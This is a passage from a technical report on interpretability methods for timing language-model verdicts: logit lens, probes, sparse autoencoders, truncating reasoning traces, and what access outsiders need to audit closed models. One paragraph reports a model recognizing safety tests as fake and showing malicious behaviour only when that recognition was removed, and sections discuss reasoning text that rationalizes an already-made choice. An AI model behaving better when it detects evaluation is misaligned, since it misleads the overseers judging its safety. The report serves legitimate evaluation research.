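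Kumaran and colleagues found that a confidence rating draws on a state stored before the request. This need not conflict with Martorell and Bianchi's result, because the two studies measured different things. Kumaran and colleagues studied confidence in one short answer, stored at a known token, whereas Martorell and Bianchi averaged a probe over a whole reply to look for a mood, which the model may not store in one place. Asking about a verdict is more like asking for a confidence rating, so the 2.0% should not be taken as an estimate of how well models can report on their verdicts.

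With verdicts, the order of the questions matters most, because a request for a rating can change the state that produces the answer only if it comes before the answer. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* reports a direct test that ran the same tasks with and without a request for confidence. Accuracy did not change, but the probabilities shifted modestly in base models, which have had no training to follow instructions. Such a shift could reverse a verdict with a small margin.

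### Evidence of limited introspection

Models can sometimes report on their internal states. In a 2025 experiment that Balani and Panda describe, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic injected a known concept into a model's activations and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Because the experimenter chose the concept, they can check the model's report against it. Balani and Panda describe the effect in follow-up studies as real but partial and inconsistent. Martorell and Bianchi cite later work in which the residual stream showed that a model had detected an injection even when the model denied it in its written reply.

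Training can improve such reports. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, fine-tuned models to describe SAE features of Llama-3.1-8B. They inserted a feature's direction into the prompt as if it were a token's vector and asked what kind of text activates the feature. A judge model then scored each description against the feature's existing label on a scale from 0 to 100.

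| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B without training | 40.1 |
| Label of the most similar feature in the training set | 58.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 70.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, trained | 63.9 or 74.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 76.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, trained | 77.0 |

The two scores for the 70-billion-parameter model depend on how the researchers converted the smaller model's vectors for it. Li and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own internals, because a trained Llama-3.1-8B did better than a much larger model. But Llama-3-8B, an earlier version with different weights, did equally well, so the advantage doesn't require a model to be explaining itself. It may come from having similar internal states, which Li and colleagues also found to be associated with better explanations.

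Li and colleagues also trained models to predict the results of activation patching, and to predict whether removing part of a prompt, such as a hint, would change the answer. The second task is close to explaining a verdict, and anyone can check the prediction by removing the hint. In both tasks, models again tended to explain themselves better than other models explained them.

However, training produces an explainer that differs from the original model. Li and colleagues kept the original model fixed and trained a copy to explain it. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behaviour, the models became better at predicting that behaviour, but the training also changed it. A verdict study that used a trained explainer would have to report it as a separate instrument, with its own error rate.

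### When an account is worth collecting

A model's verbal account of its decision is useful when it can be tested. Suppose a judge model's stated reason for choosing answer B is that B was more accurate, but the SAE features that predict its verdicts respond to length. An investigator can shorten B without removing any facts and run the question again. If the verdict changes, length mattered. The stated reason also suggests a second test, such as adding an error to B while keeping its length the same.

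Confidence ratings are also worth collecting to learn whether a model will stick to its verdict, though a probe may predict this better. A study of whether a model's explanations are faithful has to collect those explanations anyway. There is much less reason to ask an ordinary model at which layer it decided, because its answer could be stable and plausible without depending on the layers. *Strangers to Themselves* shows this for predictions about behaviour.

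### How to ask without disturbing the reading

The safest procedure is to finish the internal reading before asking for the account:

1. Run the original question without mentioning a later rating anywhere in the prompt, including the system prompt. Save the verdict margin and the states at the decision position and just after the answer.
2. Copy the conversation, add the rating question to the copy, and discard the copy afterwards. Use a new copy for each question, so that one rating cannot affect the next.
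3. Ask in a fixed format, and read the rating from the token probabilities where possible.
4. Repeat the request with the control questions described below.

In step 2, the states before the added question stay the same, apart from rounding, because the earlier text is identical. They change if the investigator writes a new prompt around the old question and answer. For example, the confidence prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) begins with an introduction to a question and an earlier answer. That prompt works for collecting a rating, but the verdict reading should come from the original run.

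The same prompt lists ten labelled classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and includes an instruction not to explain the choice. Every label starts with a different word. If the first tokens also differ, the investigator can read the rating from the logits at a single position, as with a verdict.

For a rating in digits, the probability-weighted average is more informative than the most likely digit. If the model gives 50% to 6, 30% to 7 and 20% to 9, the average is 6.9, while the most likely digit is 6. In *Don't Ask*, the average correlated at 0.44 with the wellbeing probe after the question, versus 0.35 for the most likely digit and 0.31 for a sampled one. As with any forced choice, it helps to check that the permitted answers hold most of the probability.

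The choice of controls depends on what the rating is supposed to measure. A neutral question in the same format, such as one about the answer's length, shows how much any question would change a later reading. Asking for the rating twice in different words, with the answer held fixed, shows how stable the rating is. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) provides a third control by presenting the same answer once as the model's own and once as the user's. If the rating is higher when the answer is presented as the model's own, part of the rating reflects whom the answer is attributed to.

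A further check is to ask the model how confident AI models in general would be. Suppose that, over 200 questions, a model's stated confidence has a correlation of 0.60 with the size of its saved verdict margin. If its estimate for AI models in general has a correlation of 0.58 with the same margin, its stated confidence may mostly reflect how hard the question looks. If that second correlation is only 0.20, its stated confidence probably contains information about its own verdict.

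Researchers who also compare ratings with correctness should check the answers marked wrong. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, automatic scoring marked 14 of DeepSeek's 100 answers wrong. A later audit found that four of the 14 were correct and excluded a fifth because the question's correct answer was disputed. Without the audit, high confidence in those four answers would have looked like overconfidence.

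## Models that reason in text before they answer

Many current models write out their reasoning, often hundreds or thousands of tokens, before they answer. Each token becomes input for the tokens that follow, so a model can work something out, write it down and use it later. When the model reaches the decision position, the text may already contain a sentence such as "so the better essay is B", and the last layers only have to copy the letter. In that case, a settling layer measured at that position reflects the copying and gives little information about when the model reached its verdict.

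*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) presents evidence of such copying. When models read a finished chain of reasoning, they took the answer mainly from where the text stated it and did not retrace the steps. The steps did matter when the answer was missing. In a test with 100 correct chains, accuracy was 2% with none of the chain, 27% after two steps, 77% after four and 99% with the complete chain.

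A measurement on a model of this kind therefore needs two coordinates, the layer and the step of the reasoning.

### Finding the settling step

The procedure cuts the reasoning short at successive points and asks for the answer each time:

1. Let the model write its full reasoning and answer, and save the tokens. The final answer is the verdict.
2. Split the reasoning into steps, for instance sentences. Make one copy that stops after each step, and one with no reasoning at all.
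3. End every copy with the marker that closes the reasoning and a fixed phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is". Read the verdict margin at the next token.
4. Find the settling step, which is the lasting match applied to successive cuts instead of layers.
5. At that cut, read the margin at every layer and find the settling layer.

With $v_t$ for the forced verdict after step $t$ and $v_T$ for the final verdict, the settling step is

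$$t^* = \min\{t : v_s = v_T \text{ for every } s \ge t\}$$

Suppose a 32-layer model reasons in five steps about a yes/no question and answers "Yes". The table shows invented margins of "Yes" over "No" at six of its layers.

| Reasoning kept | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 | Layer 24 | Layer 28 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.9 | −1.1 | −1.3 |
| Step 1 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
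| Steps 1–2 | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.9 |
| Steps 1–3 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Steps 1–4 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| All five | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.1 | 3.9 | 6.1 |

The forced verdicts in the last column are No, Yes, No, Yes, Yes and Yes. The final verdict, Yes, first appears after step 1, but the settling step is 3 because the verdict stays Yes from there on. In the row for step 3, the reading settles at layer 20 (or between 17 and 20, since the table skips layers). With all five steps, it settles only at layer 28. Someone who measured only the bottom row would report that the model decides seven eighths of the way through its layers, although layer 20 already favoured the same answer two steps earlier.

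One possible explanation is that the late layers copy the answer stated in step 5. The investigator can test this by changing "yes" to "no" in step 5 and running the bottom row again. If the verdict matches the changed word despite the argument in the first four steps, the model was copying.

A forced verdict is the answer a model would give if it had to stop reasoning, which isn't quite the same as a decision it has already made. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, point out that the model still processes the tokens that ask for the answer, and can combine information as it does so. A probe on the reasoning tokens avoids this problem, but it needs a different design from the probes used for single verdicts. Linear probes on one token's state scored near chance at predicting the final answer, probably because no single position in a long text reliably holds it. Probes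 that took a learned weighted average over many tokens did much better in the second half of DeepSeek-R1's layers and the last three quarters of GPT-OSS 120B's.

The forced answer is also a better place than the reasoning to look for decision features. SAE features active during the reasoning may mark something else, such as uncertainty and reflection. *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) found features of this kind in a smaller DeepSeek model.

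### How early models commit

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) made three models give an answer after every sentence of their reasoning on mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. They used a steepest-change rule, placing the commitment at the sentence that raised the model's confidence most. Gemma 4 often reached this point after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. The change was usually abrupt. In gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition problems, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

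These percentages exclude the earliest commitments by design. Scalena and colleagues dropped every trace (one written-out chain of reasoning) in which the model answered correctly without reasoning, or in which reasoning added less than 0.5 to the probability of the correct answer. Their rule also needs a change for yes/no verdicts. They define confidence as the probability of the leading answer, so a model that goes from 90% "No" to 90% "Yes" shows no rise in confidence. Tracking the probability of the final verdict instead captures this shift.

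*Drop the Act* (2026) instead uses a first-match rule, which dates commitment to the first cut at which the forced answer is correct. If "Yes" is correct in the invented grid, the rule dates commitment to step 1. It would then class step 2 as performative (reading like deliberation although the answer was already available), even though the forced answer after step 2 was "No".

Such reversals are common in real traces. Scalena and colleagues found that in many traces the model made one or more confident guesses, with an average probability of 0.69, that it later dropped. These traces were more than twice as long as those in which the model went straight to its final answer (688 tokens against 306).

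Scalena and colleagues also tested whether the text after the commitment point still matters, by changing some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to hard mathematics problems. When they kept only the text up to that point and altered 20% of its numbers, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs. When they kept the full text and altered 20% of the numbers after that point, it stayed the same in 95%. With half of the numbers altered, the figures were 27% and 72%. They conclude that the later text has little to no influence. That seems too strong, because altering half of the later numbers changed the answer in 28% of runs, even though the earlier text was intact.

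### The study of performative traces

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, used models' internal states to determine when they committed to an answer. They ran nine open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using greedy decoding on seven benchmarks covering mathematics, logic, planning, knowledge and science. Three of the models were versions of Qwen2.5 trained further to reason like DeepSeek-R1.

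A step counted as internally committed if, at its end, the logit lens gave the correct answer's token a probability above 0.3, and as committed in writing if the correct answer had appeared anywhere in the text so far. The two measures agreed on only 61.9% of steps, averaged over models and benchmarks. Any threshold between 0.1 and 0.5 gave nearly the same average.

This is weaker evidence about verdicts than it seems. Both measures are defined in terms of the correct answer, so neither detects when a model commits to a wrong one. A trace also counts as committed in writing even if it only mentions the correct answer as a possibility. The method section doesn't describe any prompt that asks for the answer at the end of a step, where the next token would normally begin another sentence.

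In one of the study's examples, Qwen2.5-14B derived that an expression is at least 16, and the lens gave the answer a probability of 0.00. In the next step the model wrote "Therefore, the minimum value is 16", and the probability was 1.00. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the lens may be detecting the answer's token here rather than knowledge of the solution.

Differences in reasoning also don't easily explain the variation between models. On MMLU-Pro, the two measures agreed on 90% of steps for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, 19% for the 14-billion version and 90% for the 32-billion one. Such a large difference within one family may have more to do with answer format or tokenization, though the study doesn't test this.

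Li and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to models that keep writing after they have settled internally. They class 58% of the 168,302 mismatches as "confabulated steps", in which the internal probability barely changes. In a check of 1,704 such steps, the committed answer never changed, but those are less than 2% of the class. The definition also covers the opposite case, in which the text has named the answer but the internal probability stays low. That case may be common, because about 85% of confabulated steps came from traces in which the internal commitment did not come at least two steps before the written one.

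Two interventions give some support to their reading. In the first, accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher when they cut the reasoning at a confabulated step than when they cut it at a random step. However, they chose the confabulated step where the correct answer's probability was highest, which biases the comparison in its favour. The advantage over a step one or two places away was 2.8 points, and on the mathematics and science benchmarks it was about zero. In the second, they replaced only the confabulated step's text, using text from another trace. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points, compared with about 2 points when they replaced other steps. On one logic benchmark, though, replacing the confabulated step lowered accuracy by 8.8 points, so the step's text did have some effect there.

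### The late rise and the ablation

The probability of the correct answer stayed near chance in the early layers and often rose steeply near the end. In Llama 3.1 8B, more than 80% of the rise usually came in the last 13% of the layers, or about four of 32. In the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek version of Qwen, the last layer's probability on mathematics problems was 65,600 times the first layer's. The ratio is this large because the first layer's probability was near zero, and a rise from 0.00001 to 0.656, for example, would produce it.

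A late rise could mean that the model decides late, that the late layers copy an answer from the text, or that the logit lens cannot read the earlier layers. Comparing the profile at the settling step with the profile at the end of the reasoning could help separate the first two explanations. Testing the third requires another way to read the layers, such as a probe.

To test whether the answer's direction matters, Li and colleagues ablated it at one layer. They took the direction $\hat{d}$ from the answer token's row in the unembedding matrix and added a strength $\alpha$ to the usual formula:

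$$\tilde{h} = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot \hat{d})\,\hat{d}$$

They then let the model write a new response and counted how often it went from correct to incorrect or the reverse. These are the shares for the two 32-billion-parameter models, at four depths:

| Model | Benchmark | 50% | 75% | 86% | 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek version | MATH-500 | 40% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| DeepSeek version | ProsQA | 10% | 25% | 55% | 30% |
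| DeepSeek version | GPQA-Diamond | 10% | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5 | MATH-500 | 25% | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5 | ProsQA | 15% | 10% | 30% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 | GPQA-Diamond | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 55% on ProsQA, a planning task about invented categories such as "wumpus", is the largest effect in the study, out of 24 values in the table. It comes from 11 of 20 questions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 32% to 77%. On MATH-500, the effect on the same model was largest at half depth, so the results do not point to one late layer where answers form.

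The strength of the edit is a bigger problem. With $\alpha = 1$, the formula removes the state's component along the direction. Li and colleagues also tried 3, 5 and 10, and report the result for whichever strength changed the answer's probability most. If the component is 2, a strength of 5 changes it to −8, a large push in the opposite direction. Some of the responses collapsed into repeated fragments such as "umpump". A model that can no longer write the word will get the question wrong whatever it has decided, and the fragment "ump" may belong to several of the invented words. Li and colleagues report no comparison with a random direction. The ablation shows that the model needs this direction to produce its answer, but not that the direction carried the decision.

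### An unexplained figure about judges

Judge models often write their reasoning before the verdict, but Mukherjee and Sitaram report a figure that seems to mean about 80% of verdicts were fixed before the reasoning began. The figure is in an appendix table of judges' failings, where the row "CoT pre-commit" (CoT stands for chain of thought) has the value "≈ 0.80" and the unit "frac. before".

The paper doesn't specify which judges or how many items the figure covers, or whether the researchers forced a verdict, used a lens or trained a probe. Their results on causal decision depth don't help explain the figure, because they concern layers at a single position. The figure is therefore a reason to make the measurement but shouldn't count as a result.

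Even a well-documented agreement rate of 80% could be little better than chance. Suppose a judge picks option A on 90% of pairs when it must answer at once, and on 85% after reasoning. If the two verdicts were independent, they would agree on 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 78% of pairs. A useful study would force a verdict before the reasoning, with the answers shown in both orders, compare it with the verdict after the reasoning, and report how far the agreement exceeds this chance level.

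### Rationalization or an easy question

If the model's decision has settled before the reasoning starts, the text may be a rationalization of a choice the model made on other grounds, or the question may have been so easy that the model did not need to reason. The settling step is zero in both cases.

Question difficulty explains part of the pattern. Boppana and colleagues compared probes and forced answers with a second language model that classified whether the reasoning text had reached an answer. On MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly require recall, the probes and forced answers predicted DeepSeek-R1's final choice well from the beginning, long before the second model could. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. The average gap between the rates at which the probe and the second model improved was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux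 and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast was smaller for GPT-OSS, with gaps of 0.435 and 0.227. The final MMLU answer was also detectable earlier in larger models than in smaller ones, as one would expect if larger models can recall more of the answers without reasoning.

Models also often keep their initial answers to forecasting questions, which are harder to class as easy. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), the answer a model gave without reasoning matched the one it gave most often after reasoning on 67% of test questions, and on 56% of the most recent ones. Reasoning mostly made the model more confident in its leading answer, and improved performance by only 1.9 percentage points.

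Elsewhere, reasoning makes a large difference. Five of the models that Li and colleagues tested averaged 27.0% accuracy without reasoning and 68.6% with it. On ProsQA, accuracy without reasoning was near zero. Yet in their example of a ProsQA trace, the lens showed a firm commitment to the correct answer from the first step. The low accuracy without reasoning is another reason to doubt that the lens was detecting a decision in that trace.

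Timing alone can't separate rationalization from an easy question, because it doesn't show what the verdict depends on. *Drop the Act* also distinguishes when an answer becomes available from whether the written steps caused it. For a judge, the earlier test of stated reasons can help. In that test, a researcher changes an essay's length, then its accuracy, and sees which change flips the verdict. If changing the length flips it, although the reasoning cites only accuracy, the reasoning is a rationalization. If only changing the accuracy flips it, an easy question is the better explanation.

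A model can also move away from an early leaning. Boppana and colleagues found that passages where a model backtracks or reconsiders occurred almost only in responses where the probe showed a large shift at some point, though not consistently at the same step. The answer can change even after the reasoning is finished. When Li and colleagues added "Wait, let me verify each step..." after the reasoning and let the model continue, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on 40 logic problems rose from 27.5% to 77.5%. On another logic benchmark, adding the same text lowered Llama's accuracy from 87.5% to 65%. A settling step therefore holds for the text the model actually wrote, but may not hold for other continuations.

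### Why one trace is not enough

Replaying a saved trace gives the same grid each time. But programs usually sample the reasoning, so a new trace may contain different reasoning, settle at a different step and end in a different verdict.

In a small check, Li and colleagues sampled three traces for each of 60 questions. All three traces gave the same answer on 75% of the questions for Llama on mathematics, and on 93% for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek version on ProsQA. The check covered accuracy, length and answers, but not the step at which the models committed. Scalena and colleagues found that two traces of the same problem tended to pass through the same intermediate guesses, with a median overlap of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the path depends partly on the problem.

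The most direct test of whether a decision has settled at a given step is to cut the reasoning there and have the model finish it many times. In the invented grid, the margin of 2.4 after step 3 corresponds to a 92% probability of "Yes" if the model is forced to answer at that point. If only 14 of 20 continuations end in "Yes", the share is 70%, with a standard error of about 10 points. The later reasoning would then be changing the answer more often than the forced-answer probability implies, and it would be too early to call the decision settled at step 3.

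For a set of questions, each trace needs its own settling step, measured against its own verdict, because averaging would cancel the margins of traces with opposite verdicts. Traces differ in length, so the settling step is best given both as a count and as a fraction of the reasoning. Ten traces for each of 30 questions make 300 grids but only 30 independent cases, as with repeated runs of a paraphrase.

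## What access each measurement needs and who has it

Resampling a reasoning trace requires only the ability to have the model continue a text. Finding the settling layer requires reading the model's internal state after every layer, and patching requires changing a state in the middle of a run. Anyone with suitable hardware can do all three on an open model, because its developer publishes the weights. With a closed model, outsiders can do only what the developer's interface allows.

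| Access | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Text only | Counting answers over repeated runs, reordering options, rewording questions |
| Token probabilities | The final verdict margin from a single run, but no layers |
| Reading internal states | Probes at every layer, features from ready-made SAEs |
| The output matrix and final normalization as well | The logit lens, direct logit attribution |
| Changing states during a run | Patching, steering, ablation |
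| Weights, training text and computing power | Fitting lenses, training SAEs |

Repeated sampling can estimate a small final margin quite well. If 100 replies contain 82 "Yes" and 18 "No", the estimated margin is ln(82/18) = 1.52, with a standard error of about 0.26. Large margins are harder to estimate because "No" replies are rare. At a margin of 6, about one reply in 400 is "No", so 100 replies will probably all be "Yes", which shows only that the margin is likely above 3.5. The estimate also depends on the sampling settings. At a temperature of 0.5, for example, the apparent margin is twice the real one.

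Token probabilities give the margin directly. Some interfaces list only the most likely tokens, but the lowest probability listed is still an upper limit for any unlisted token. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.93 and the last token listed has 0.004, an unlisted "No" has at most 0.004, so the margin is at least 5.4. Dixon left internal states out of scope and found that probabilities calculated from the models' tokens were more accurate than the numerical confidence the models printed.

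The last row of the table covers methods that need different kinds of access. Training an SAE requires saved states from a large amount of text, but not the model's weights. A tuned lens requires the saved states, the output matrix and the model's final predictions. Only the Jacobian lens requires a backward pass through the model. A developer could therefore let outsiders train SAEs and tuned lenses without sharing the whole model.

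### What deeper access adds

More access doesn't always give a better answer. Mukherjee and Sitaram compared several ways of improving a judge's verdicts across six judges and four benchmarks.

| Method | Access needed | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's verdict in one order | Text only | 0.568 |
| Majority of five sampled verdicts | Text only | 0.581 |
| Verdict averaged over both orders | Token probabilities | 0.600 |
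| Prompt telling the judge to ignore length and position | Text only | 0.617 |
| Probe on logit-lens readings | Internal states and output matrix | 0.682 |

As in the larger comparison of 50 judges, the probe's advantage depended on the benchmark. It beat the other methods by 0.17 to 0.21 on LLMBar and RewardBench 2 but did not beat them on JudgeBench or Chatbot Arena. The probe was the only method fitted to the 256 human labels, so part of its gain may come from the labels rather than the deeper access.

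Mukherjee and Sitaram found the same pattern when they tested which signal best identifies the verdicts to trust. On LLMBar, the probe's confidence scored 0.822 and the verdict margin scored 0.431 (higher is better). On JudgeBench, they scored 0.555 and 0.567. Checking first how well length alone predicts the labels is therefore sensible, and it needs no access to the judge.

### Storage and computing costs

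Reading a verdict at every layer takes little storage if the investigator saves only the decision position. For 10,000 prompts in a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per state, at 2 bytes per number, the total is

$$10{,}000 \times 32 \times 4{,}096 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 2.6 \text{ GB}$$

Saving every position of 500-token prompts would take 500 times as much storage as saving one position per prompt, or about 1.3 TB. Ten reasoning traces for each of 30 questions, at 2,000 tokens per trace, would take about 157 GB. An investigator who has already chosen the option tokens can compute the margins during the run and save only those, which takes 1.3 MB for 10,000 prompts at 4 bytes per number. But nobody can later train a probe on states that weren't saved.

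The probe itself can be tiny, but running it requires access to every layer of the full model. For a judge with 24 billion parameters and 40 layers, Mukherjee and Sitaram's probe has one weight per layer and a constant, for a total of 41 parameters, or 164 bytes. Its inputs come from all 40 layers of the judge, whose weights take about 47 GB at 2 bytes per parameter. Each item needs two forward passes (complete runs of a prompt through the model), one for each answer order.

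Retraining the same judge meant updating 23.6 billion parameters on 16 high-end graphics processors and storing a 94 GB file. With the same 3,349 human labels, the probe scored 0.753 on the test items, the retrained judge 0.659 and the original judge 0.700, but the researchers had not tuned the training recipe. The probe needs less compute but doesn't always score higher. In a separate comparison with 256 labels, the probe reached 0.634 and low-rank adaptation reached 0.724.

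Interventions multiply the number of runs. Patching one position at each of 32 layers, for 500 pairs of prompts in both directions, takes 32,000 patched runs. Memory can also limit which models can be patched. Mukherjee and Sitaram patched only the 41 judges that fitted their memory budget and whose layers their software could reach. They could read five larger models, with 70 to 405 billion parameters, but not patch them. At 2 bytes per parameter, the largest model's weights alone take 810 GB, so publishing a model's weights doesn't give everyone write access in practice.

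Training SAEs for a whole family of models takes more resources than any other step. For its Gemma 2 collection, Google DeepMind used about 15% of the computing power used to train Gemma 2 9B and stored about 20 pebibytes of saved states (*Gemma Scope*, 2024). For the next collection, it stored about 110 petabytes and trained more than 1 trillion parameters (Google DeepMind, 2025).

A verdict study needs SAEs for only a few layers, which takes far less computation. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) trained SAEs on about 50 million tokens from one layer of Gemma-2-2B. Each state has 2,304 numbers, so saving them all at 2 bytes per number would take about 230 GB. At the 12 hours per SAE that Korznikov and colleagues reported for the same model, training one SAE for each of three layers would take a day and a half on one graphics processor. Ready-made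 software also helps. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) trained SAEs for two small Qwen3 models with a public library, mostly at its default settings.

### SAE collections for open models

Often there is no need to train anything. These are the main public collections as of late 2026:

| Collection | Models | Version | Layers | Where in the layer |
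|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2: 2B, 9B, 27B | Mainly base | All in 2B and 9B, some in 27B | Residual stream, attention, MLP |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3: 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | Base and instruction-tuned | All | Residual stream, attention, MLP |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3: 1.7B, 8B, 30B-A3B; Qwen3.5: 2B, 9B, 27B, 35B-A3B | Base, except Qwen3.5-27B, which is instruction-tuned | All | Residual stream |
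| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | Base | All | Residual stream, attention, MLP |

Most verdict studies use instruction-tuned models, so it matters which version of a model an SAE was made for. For *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) adapted each base-model SAE to the instruction-tuned model, using real users' prompts and Gemma's own replies. These SAEs should suit a decision position in a chat better than SAEs trained only on web pages. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers an instruction-tuned model only at 27 billion parameters. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) partly fills this gap with SAEs for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

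Dictionary sizes vary within a collection. Gemma Scope 2 has SAEs with about 16,000 and 256,000 features at every layer. It also has residual-stream SAEs with about a million features at four layers per model, roughly 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through. In the 27-billion-parameter model, these are layers 16, 31, 40 and 53. For one combination of dictionary size and sparsity, the collection includes SAEs trained with extra random seeds at the same four layers. An investigator can use these to repeat a feature search with a second SAE without training one. The base and instruction-tuned SAEs for a layer can't serve this purpose, because one was initialized from the other.

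Downloading a whole collection of SAEs is rarely worthwhile. Each Qwen-Scope SAE for Qwen3-8B has 65,536 features, so its encoder and decoder contain about 537 million parameters. The SAEs for all 36 layers have 19 billion parameters in total, more than twice as many as the model.

A mismatch in layer numbering can spoil a measurement made with a downloaded SAE. Gemma Scope 2 counts layers from 0 and Qwen-Scope counts from 1, so "layer 20" is the 21st layer in Gemma Scope 2 and the 20th in Qwen-Scope. An investigator who found a settling layer with other software should check which convention that software uses.

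The second is how states are processed before they reach the SAE. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an SAE that OpenAI released for GPT-2 needs centred and normalized inputs, while users can apply the Gemma Scope weights directly. Qwen-Scope's developers left unusually large states out of training but did not specify the exact threshold. The Qwen Team found such states mostly at the first token of a text, so a reading at the decision position should usually be safe, but an average over the whole prompt may not be.

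The software library SAELens loads many of these SAEs, and Neuronpedia shows features in a browser and offers a steering tool. Neuronpedia is good for a first look, but its labels need checking. For example, a feature at layer 25 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct has the machine-written label "instances of decision-making and planning processes". The output tokens it most promotes are "decided", "decide" and "decides", so it may just help the model write about decisions and have no special connection with whether the model answers "Yes" or "No". The feature's page shows no example texts that activate it, so a visitor can't check the label there.

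Future models may not get the same coverage. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* reports that the team has given basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

A ready-made SAE also can't replace access to the full state. Qian and Scherrer reproduced Gemma-3-4B's early switch to English by adding a single direction to the full state, but couldn't reproduce it with any set of SAE features. Someone with only the feature activations would have missed that direction.

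### What outsiders can learn about a closed model

An ordinary interface to a closed model returns text and, with some providers, token probabilities. An investigator can use these to measure a verdict and test whether it survives a change of option order or wording, but not to find a settling layer. For a model that reasons first, the investigator may also be unable to find the settling step, because that requires seeing the full reasoning and making the model continue from a shortened copy. This is impossible when the provider shows only a summary of the reasoning.

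The developer can make every measurement in this report. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes how Anthropic used the Jacobian lens in safety tests of its own models. The lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", a sign that the model had recognized the situation as a test. Removing these representations could bring out malicious behaviour the model had not otherwise shown. An evaluator with access only to the model's replies would have seen the better behaviour and might have misjudged the model's safety.

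The paper includes interactive readings of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for selected prompts. Outsiders can inspect these examples, but they can't read the model's layers on a new prompt. The examples therefore don't show how often the lens would give misleading readings on prompts that someone else chose.

An outside evaluator's agreement with the developer determines what they can measure. Even an evaluator working inside the company might have only a chat window. For the measurements described here, the agreement should specify whether evaluators can run their own prompts, save the model's states at every layer and change those states during a run. It should also name the model version, because the version under study may differ from the one the public uses.

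A developer could help by running the evaluator's prompts and returning only the verdict margin at every layer (the 1.3 MB file from the earlier example). The evaluator could then calculate settling layers under several rules without receiving the weights or the full states. Probes, SAE features and patching would still require more access.

### Whether results carry over from an open model

The order of the stages in a decision seems to carry over between models better than the exact layers do. The stages that Qian and Scherrer identified came in the same order in all three of their open models, but a passage's content began to matter at 50% of the depth in Gemma, 59% in Qwen and 44% in Llama. In a closed model with 80 layers, that range would run from layer 35 to layer 48. This estimate assumes that the closed model resembles the three open ones, which have 4 to 9 billion parameters, and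 a much larger model may not.

Some evidence suggests that biases take a similar form in different models. Mukherjee and Sitaram report that directions taken from one judge also shifted another judge's scores, although each judge represents the bias in its own coordinates. A closed judge may well have a direction for answer length too, but finding it would require access to that judge's internal states. Probes that transfer between judges also require access to the new judge's internal states.

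A judge's outputs also don't show how much information its internal states contain. Mukherjee and Sitaram ranked their 50 judges by verdict accuracy and by probe accuracy, and the two rankings had an average correlation of only 0.55 across eight benchmarks, and 0.20 on LLMBar. The rankings had different top judges on seven of the eight benchmarks. If outputs are such a poor guide to the internals of open judges, there is little reason to trust them for a closed one.

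An open-model result is most useful for suggesting a test that works on text. If length drives the verdicts of several open judges, an investigator can repeat the earlier length test on the closed judge. A positive result would show that the closed judge has the same bias, but not that the bias arises in the same way.

### How to check a developer's reading

Suppose a developer reports that a closed judge's verdicts settle at layer 40 and that a direction for answer length strongly affects them. An outsider could check parts of this claim without seeing the weights:

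1. Compare the final layer with the public model. If the developer reports a final margin of 1.5 for "Yes" over "No", about 82 of 100 sampled answers should be "Yes", give or take 8. A count of 60 would mean that the reading came from a different model, prompt or setting.
2. Send new questions, including pairs that differ in one detail that should reverse the verdict. The developer returns the readings for every layer without knowing which questions form pairs. A sound reading should reverse along with the verdict.
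3. Test what the claim implies about behaviour. If length matters as much as the developer reports, changing only the length of an answer should change some verdicts.
4. Ask for steered replies to 20 questions, each with a second reply steered along a random direction at the same strength. The outsider then guesses which reply came from the length direction. Guessing at random gives 15 or more correct answers only about 2% of the time.

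The first check is the easiest but covers only the last layer, so a developer could report the correct final margin and still have used a faulty lens at layer 20. The second and fourth checks can expose an honest mistake of this kind, but they rely on the developer to run the agreed procedure and report the results accurately. Repeating the method on an open model tests the software and the general approach, but not the reading of the closed model.

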